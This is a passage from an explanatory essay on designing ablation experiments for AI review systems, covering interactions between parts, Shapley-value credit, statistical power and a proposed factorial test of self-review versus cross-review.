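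The gain also has to be large enough to change what the customer does with the output. In *Dual‑Model Researcher*, a report for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, Berry (2026) concludes that the multi-model modes may make first drafts more reliable, but that people still need to review and validate them.

The cause of the improvement matters more when the customer has other options. In GitHub's figures, Opus alone beat Sonnet with a reviewer, so a customer choosing between them needs to know the price and speed of each. GitHub did not report either. Critique requires an organisation's administrator to allow Anthropic's models. If GPT could improve its own drafts as much in a new session, an organisation could get the same benefit without involving a second AI provider.

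## Why ablations struggle to credit a single mechanism

The comparisons that GitHub and Microsoft left out are all ablations. Running them would help, but if the parts of a system overlap or depend on each other, the result of ablating one part depends on which others are present. Researchers can then run two careful ablations of the same system and credit different parts.

### Four designs

Suppose a team improves a code reviewer by adding two parts. If the parts are a checklist of common mistakes and an instruction to read the code twice, they overlap, because both help mainly with careless slips. If the parts are the ability to run code and an instruction to try unusual inputs, neither is useful without the other.

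| Share of errors caught | Overlapping parts | Interdependent parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 40% | 40% |
| First part only | 50% | 40% |
| Second part only | 50% | 40% |
| Both parts | 52% | 52% |

Both pairs add 12 points. If the team removes one part from the full system, it loses 2 points in the overlapping case and 12 in the interdependent case. If it adds one part alone, it gains 10 points or nothing. If it adds the parts in sequence, whichever goes first gets 10 points and the other gets 2 in the overlapping case, while in the interdependent case the first gets nothing and the second gets all 12. Only testing all combinations, called a full factorial design, reveals the relationship between the parts, which statisticians measure as an interaction:

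interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

This is −8 points for the overlapping parts and +12 for the interdependent ones. The drawback is that testing every combination of five parts takes 32 versions of the system, compared with six for removing one part at a time.

Ablation tables that add modules one at a time are easy to misread. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research assistants, includes a task in which accuracy rises from 61.2 to 66.2 with module A, to 67.2 with B added, and to 67.7 with C. The intended takeaway, that A provides the largest gain, is true in this order, but B might also have raised accuracy by 5 points if it had been added first.

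Removing a part also means deciding what to put in its place. To test whether a critique's content matters, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares a critique written for the text with three alternatives: no critique, one generic critique used for every text, and a real critique of another text. The generic critique controls for the effect of a general request to improve. The critique of another text also controls for the critic's style, much as unrelated text did in the debate experiments.

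### Circe's three parts

A recent method of self-assessment has few enough parts to test every combination. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, score a model's answer without asking the model anything further. Their score combines three signals:

- Interaction consistency compares two kinds of processing inside the model, attention and feed-forward computation. It is high when changes that attention causes in later layers point in the same direction as earlier attention updates.
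- Representation geometry measures how far the model's internal state moves from layer to layer and how sharply it turns.
- Likelihood confidence is higher when the model assigned higher probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

They tested the score on five open models and six benchmarks, and measured it with AUROC, the ranking probability used earlier to compare confidence scores. AUROC is a percentage here, so guessing gives 50.

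| Signals used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 65.9 |
| Geometry | 66.2 |
| Likelihood | 59.5 |
| Consistency and geometry | 68.9 |
| Consistency and likelihood | 69.2 |
| Geometry and likelihood | 69.7 |
| All three | 71.8 |

Likelihood is the weakest signal on its own, but removing it from the full score reduces performance the most, by 2.9 points, compared with 2.6 for geometry and 2.1 for consistency.

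Miao and colleagues give a mathematical account of how this can happen. Measure each signal's strength by the gap between its average for right answers and its average for wrong ones, in standard deviations. Call the stronger signal's gap *δ*₁ and the weaker one's *δ*₂, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the signals among answers that are equally right or wrong. If the signals follow normal distributions with equal spread and correlation in both groups, adding the weaker signal helps only when *ρ* is below *δ*₂/*δ*₁. The best combination then has a gap *D*, where:

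*D*² = *δ*₁² + (*δ*₂ − *ρδ*₁)² / (1 − *ρ*²)

For example, a signal with a gap of 0.8 has an AUROC of 71.4. Adding a second signal that is equally strong but correlates with it at 0.9 raises the AUROC only to 71.9. Adding an uncorrelated signal half as strong instead raises it to 73.6. Similarly, a weaker reviewer can add more than a strong one that misses the same errors as the first reviewer.

However, the reversal in Circe's averages does not occur in any of the five models. For four of them, removing the signal that was strongest alone caused the largest drop in performance. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, where removing likelihood lowered performance by 7.1 points, but likelihood was not its weakest signal. That one result made likelihood's average drop the largest. Without Qwen2-1.5B, the average drops are 1.8 points for likelihood, 1.8 for consistency and 2.7 for geometry.

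The designs do disagree within models, but more mildly. For Llama3-8B, likelihood alone scored 53.8, barely above chance, and consistency alone scored 66.2. Yet removing likelihood from the full method lowered its score by 2.1 points, while removing consistency lowered it by 1.5.

### Dividing the credit

None of the simple designs divides the full score's 21.8-point lead over chance among the three signals. The signals' leads when each is used alone add up to almost 42 points, and the drops from removing each one add up to less than 8. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by averaging what a part adds over every order in which the parts could join. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, and each part's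 shares add up when games are combined.

Three signals can join in six orders. Likelihood comes first in two of them and adds 9.5 points each time. It comes second in two, adding 3.3 points after consistency and 3.6 after geometry. It comes last in the other two, adding 2.9. The average is 5.3 points. The same calculation gives 8.1 for consistency and 8.4 for geometry:

| | Consistency | Geometry | Likelihood |
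|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over chance when alone | 15.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| Cost of removal | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Shapley value | 8.1 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The shares now add up, but they don't explain how the parts produce the result. In the code-reviewer example, each part has a Shapley value of 6 points whether the parts overlap or depend on each other. A team could not tell from these values alone whether it could safely drop one part.

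The shares also depend on the starting point. Likelihood takes almost no extra computation to get with any answer, so a developer might treat it as the default and ask what the internal signals add. Likelihood then gets its full 9.5 points, and consistency and geometry share the remaining 12.2. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests 16 combinations of four modules and replaces each absent module with one run by Llama3-8B. Its values therefore measure improvement over that model, and their total would be smaller with a stronger default.

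### When self-assessment helps only in some combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five additions to a language model: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning, and "reflection", a prompt for the model to assess its progress after each step. The model answered questions that combine several facts. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their words matched the correct answer. The table shows how much reflection changed the score.

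| Reflection added to | Llama 8B, one run | Llama 8B, ten runs | Llama 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | −7.2 | −4.0 | +7.2 |
| Tools, planning and reasoning | +10.7 | −1.1 | +5.4 |
| All four other parts | 0.0 | −0.4 | −5.7 |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, reflection looks helpful when tested by adding it to tools alone, but harmful when tested by removing it from the full system. An average would hide this difference. In the first run with the smaller model, reflection had a Shapley value of only +0.4 points, although its effect ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

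Some of these swings are noise. Each run used 100 questions, and the 10.7-point gain in the first run became a small loss when Liu averaged ten runs. Only the harm from adding reflection to tools was significant over ten runs (*p* = 0.008). A factorial design can reveal interactions, but it also produces many chance patterns that look like them. Liu reports no confirmed mechanism for the interference between parts.

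### Swapping a reviewer

A team can measure how much review helps by removing the reviewer. If it instead swaps reviewer A for reviewer B, the result reflects only the difference between the two, which includes their skill, strictness and knowledge as well as whether each wrote the work. The team would still need a comparison with no reviewer to tell whether either review helped.

A swap that leaves the final result unchanged is also hard to interpret, because a later step can hide an improvement. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) studied an automated investment system that contains no language model. In simulated markets, replacing the system's estimate of market conditions with perfect knowledge did not significantly improve returns. But the next component passed on only 29% of the difference between good and bad conditions, so the test could not show whether better knowledge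 was useful. Alzahrani therefore records such results as "unresolved". Similarly, a better reviewer may leave a program's final score unchanged if the generator ignores its comments.

An invented experiment shows how a swap can mislead. Models A and B each write programs, and each reviews both sets:

| Share of errors caught | In A's work | In B's work |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 50% | 62% |
| B reviews | 36% | 40% |

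A team that looks only at A's work finds that self-review beats cross-review by 14 points. A team that looks only at B's work finds that cross-review beats self-review by 22. Both are mostly measuring A's greater skill, since A catches an average of 56% of errors and B 38%. The balanced comparison averages the two self-reviews and the two cross-reviews:

(62 + 36)/2 − (50 + 40)/2 = 49 − 45 = 4 points in favour of cross-review

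Each model now reviews both its own work and the other's, which cancels A's general advantage and any difference between the two sets in how easy the errors are to find. Greptile's test of Claude and GPT-5.5 had this structure. The answer may still be of little practical use, because A is the better reviewer of both sets and the team should therefore have A review everything, including its own work.

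Comparing a reviewer's results on its own work with its results on other models' work does not isolate the effect of self-review. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in step-by-step reasoning about audio, reports each critic's score on its own reasoning minus its score on other models' reasoning. Only two critics did better on their own. In the invented example, this measure gives −12 points for A and +4 for B, although the balanced comparison shows only a 4-point disadvantage for self-review. The results differ because A's errors are harder to find.

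### Effects too small to confirm

Even a well-designed ablation may be too small to detect what a part contributes. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a two-round debate. Three generators answer a maths problem, then three critics read all three answers and write their own. The main innovation is the critics' training signal:

signal = 2 × (critic's correctness − share of generators that were right) + a bonus or penalty for length

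Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ignoring the length term, a right answer earns 2 points if every generator was wrong and 0 if every generator was right, so training rewards critics mainly for correcting errors.

The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.9% | | |
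| Generators only | 36.7% | −5.2 | below 0.001 |
| One generator and one critic | 39.3% | −2.6 | below 0.001 |
| Extra round of debate | 43.3% | +1.4 | 0.016 |
| Two generators and two critics | 41.0% | −0.9 | 0.050 |
| Critics trained with an ordinary signal | 41.1% | −0.8 | 0.095 |
| Identical generators and identical critics | 41.3% | −0.6 | 0.166 |

Pulici and colleagues report that neither the special training signal nor the variety among agents had a statistically significant effect. Both may still contribute something. The confidence interval for the training signal, for example, runs from a benefit of 1.8 points to a harm of 0.2 points.

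A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If the training signal truly added 0.8 points, an experiment this precise would reach significance only about a third of the time. Detecting the effect four times out of five would take about 30 runs of each version. More runs would still capture only the randomness in how the models answer, but training a new set of critics might change the result by a similar amount.

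Power also depends on how much room a test leaves for improvement. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compared a same-provider critic with a cross-provider critic in a loop that strengthens software tests, using a criterion fixed in advance. The two versions differed on only five of 303 faults, all in one program, and the cross-provider critic did better on all five. With five cases, even a unanimous result has a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. On the other three programs, both versions caught nearly every fault, which left almost no difference to measure.

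Testing many parts creates the opposite risk, that of crediting a part that does nothing. In six independent tests of such parts, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 0.05 level is about 26%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the table above, only the two largest losses remain significant after the correction. The gain from an extra round is no longer significant because its *p*-value, 0.016, is above 0.05/4.

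The choice of baseline can matter more than either problem. The whole system beats the untrained model by 5.8 points if that model answers once, but by 2.0 if untrained copies also debate. The four results can be arranged as a small factorial:

| | One answer | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.1% | 39.9% | 3.8 |
| Trained | 36.7% | 41.9% | 5.2 |
| Gain from training | 0.6 | 2.0 | |

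Training appears to make debate more useful, but the "one answer" column includes only the trained generators, because the critics need an answer to criticise. The table therefore can't show whether the critics learned to criticise or just became better at maths.

Pulici and colleagues point to other evidence for the training signal. Their critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model in the same role. But any training might raise that rate, so the right comparison would be with critics trained with the ordinary signal. The large gain from adding critics could also be an effect of voting, because a critic that reads three answers can simply adopt the most common one. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the system with voting at a matched budget.

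### A factorial experiment on review

An experiment on cross-evaluation could combine the swap with the conditions that earlier studies changed together. Two models would each write the same set of programs and documents, and each would review both sets. This gives four factors and 16 conditions:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Author | Model A or model B |
| Reviewer | Model A or model B |
| Context | The original conversation or a new session |
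| Original request | Shown or hidden |

Half of the conditions are self-review and half are cross-review, so the effect of using a different model is the interaction between author and reviewer. That rules out a common way to test fewer combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studied four components with eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs of components don't distort the estimate for any single one. But this design can't separate the pairwise interactions from one another, so here the benefit of a different model would be indistinguishable from an interaction between context and request.

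None of Song's ten conditions had a different model review in the original conversation. Researchers can fill this gap by giving the other model the full conversation, either pasted into the user's message as a transcript or presented as the reviewer's own earlier turns. Both methods supply the information, but the second also puts the reviewer in the author's position. Testing both methods with the original model and a different one as reviewers would show whether any harm comes from the information or the position.

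Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) already tried the second method for single outputs in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models rated code either in a new session or as a follow-up, with the code in their own previous turn. When models rated their own code, their ratings ranked a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new session and 92% of the time as a follow-up. When the code in the previous turn came from another model, the figure stayed at 99%. Across pairs of author and rater models, ratings were inflated most when both were the same model. This suggests an interaction, in which the original context mainly harms self-review. The pattern was not universal, since ratings of risky computer actions shifted even when the rater had not produced the actions.

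The original conversation includes the request, so hiding it there is harder than in a new session. Researchers would have to delete it and check that later messages don't reveal it. They should also leave out statements of authorship. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, such statements typically changed ratings of insecure code by less than half a point out of ten, but they had larger effects in the study of story elements.

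The reviewers should be about equally strong. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model affected judges' results more than any other design choice it tested, so a difference between the reviewers could hide the effects of context and request. Researchers could match reviewers by having them check a third model's work and comparing the errors they catch and the false alarms they raise. The balanced comparison would cancel any remaining general difference in skill.

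Each review should also have the same token budget. Song matched the number of reviews but recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviewers. Reviewers in the original conversation will have more text to read, so a control could add unrelated text of similar length to the new sessions. The work should contain errors its authors made naturally, and the list of known errors should not come from either reviewer.

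Such an experiment would have to be large. Song compared a mixed pair of reviewers with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on 29 artifacts, and the confidence interval extended about 6 points either side of the estimate. If results varied as much in the new experiment, it would need about 140 artifacts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. Detecting a 4-point change in that difference between contexts would take roughly four times as many.

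### What would remain unexplained

Suppose the experiment finds that cross-review catches 4 percentage points more errors than self-review when both take place in a new session, with equal computing budgets and equally strong reviewers. Position in the conversation, extra computation and general skill could no longer explain the result. But switching to a different model would still change many things at once, including training data, architecture, writing style and the errors each developer trained its model to avoid.

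The result would also fit more than one explanation of why a model misses errors in its own work. The model may be lenient towards reasoning that resembles its own. It may lack a fact needed both to write the program and to check it. Or, while writing, it may have corrected the errors it can recognise, leaving mostly those it can't. A different reviewer would help in all three cases, whereas instructions to be stricter might reduce leniency but would not supply a missing fact.

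Researchers could test the second account by giving the model that wrote the answer the missing fact and asking it to review again. They could test for leniency or earlier self-correction by varying how a model writes or how much it checks while solving, adapting the experiments suggested for the grid of solvers and verifiers.

An experiment with two models also tests only one pair. Testing them on more programs would narrow the confidence interval for A and B, but it wouldn't show whether the result applies to C and D. Repeating the experiment with many pairs would show how much the benefit varies and whether it is larger for models whose errors are less correlated. Even then, an average over pairs could hide the differences between them, as Circe's average over five models did.
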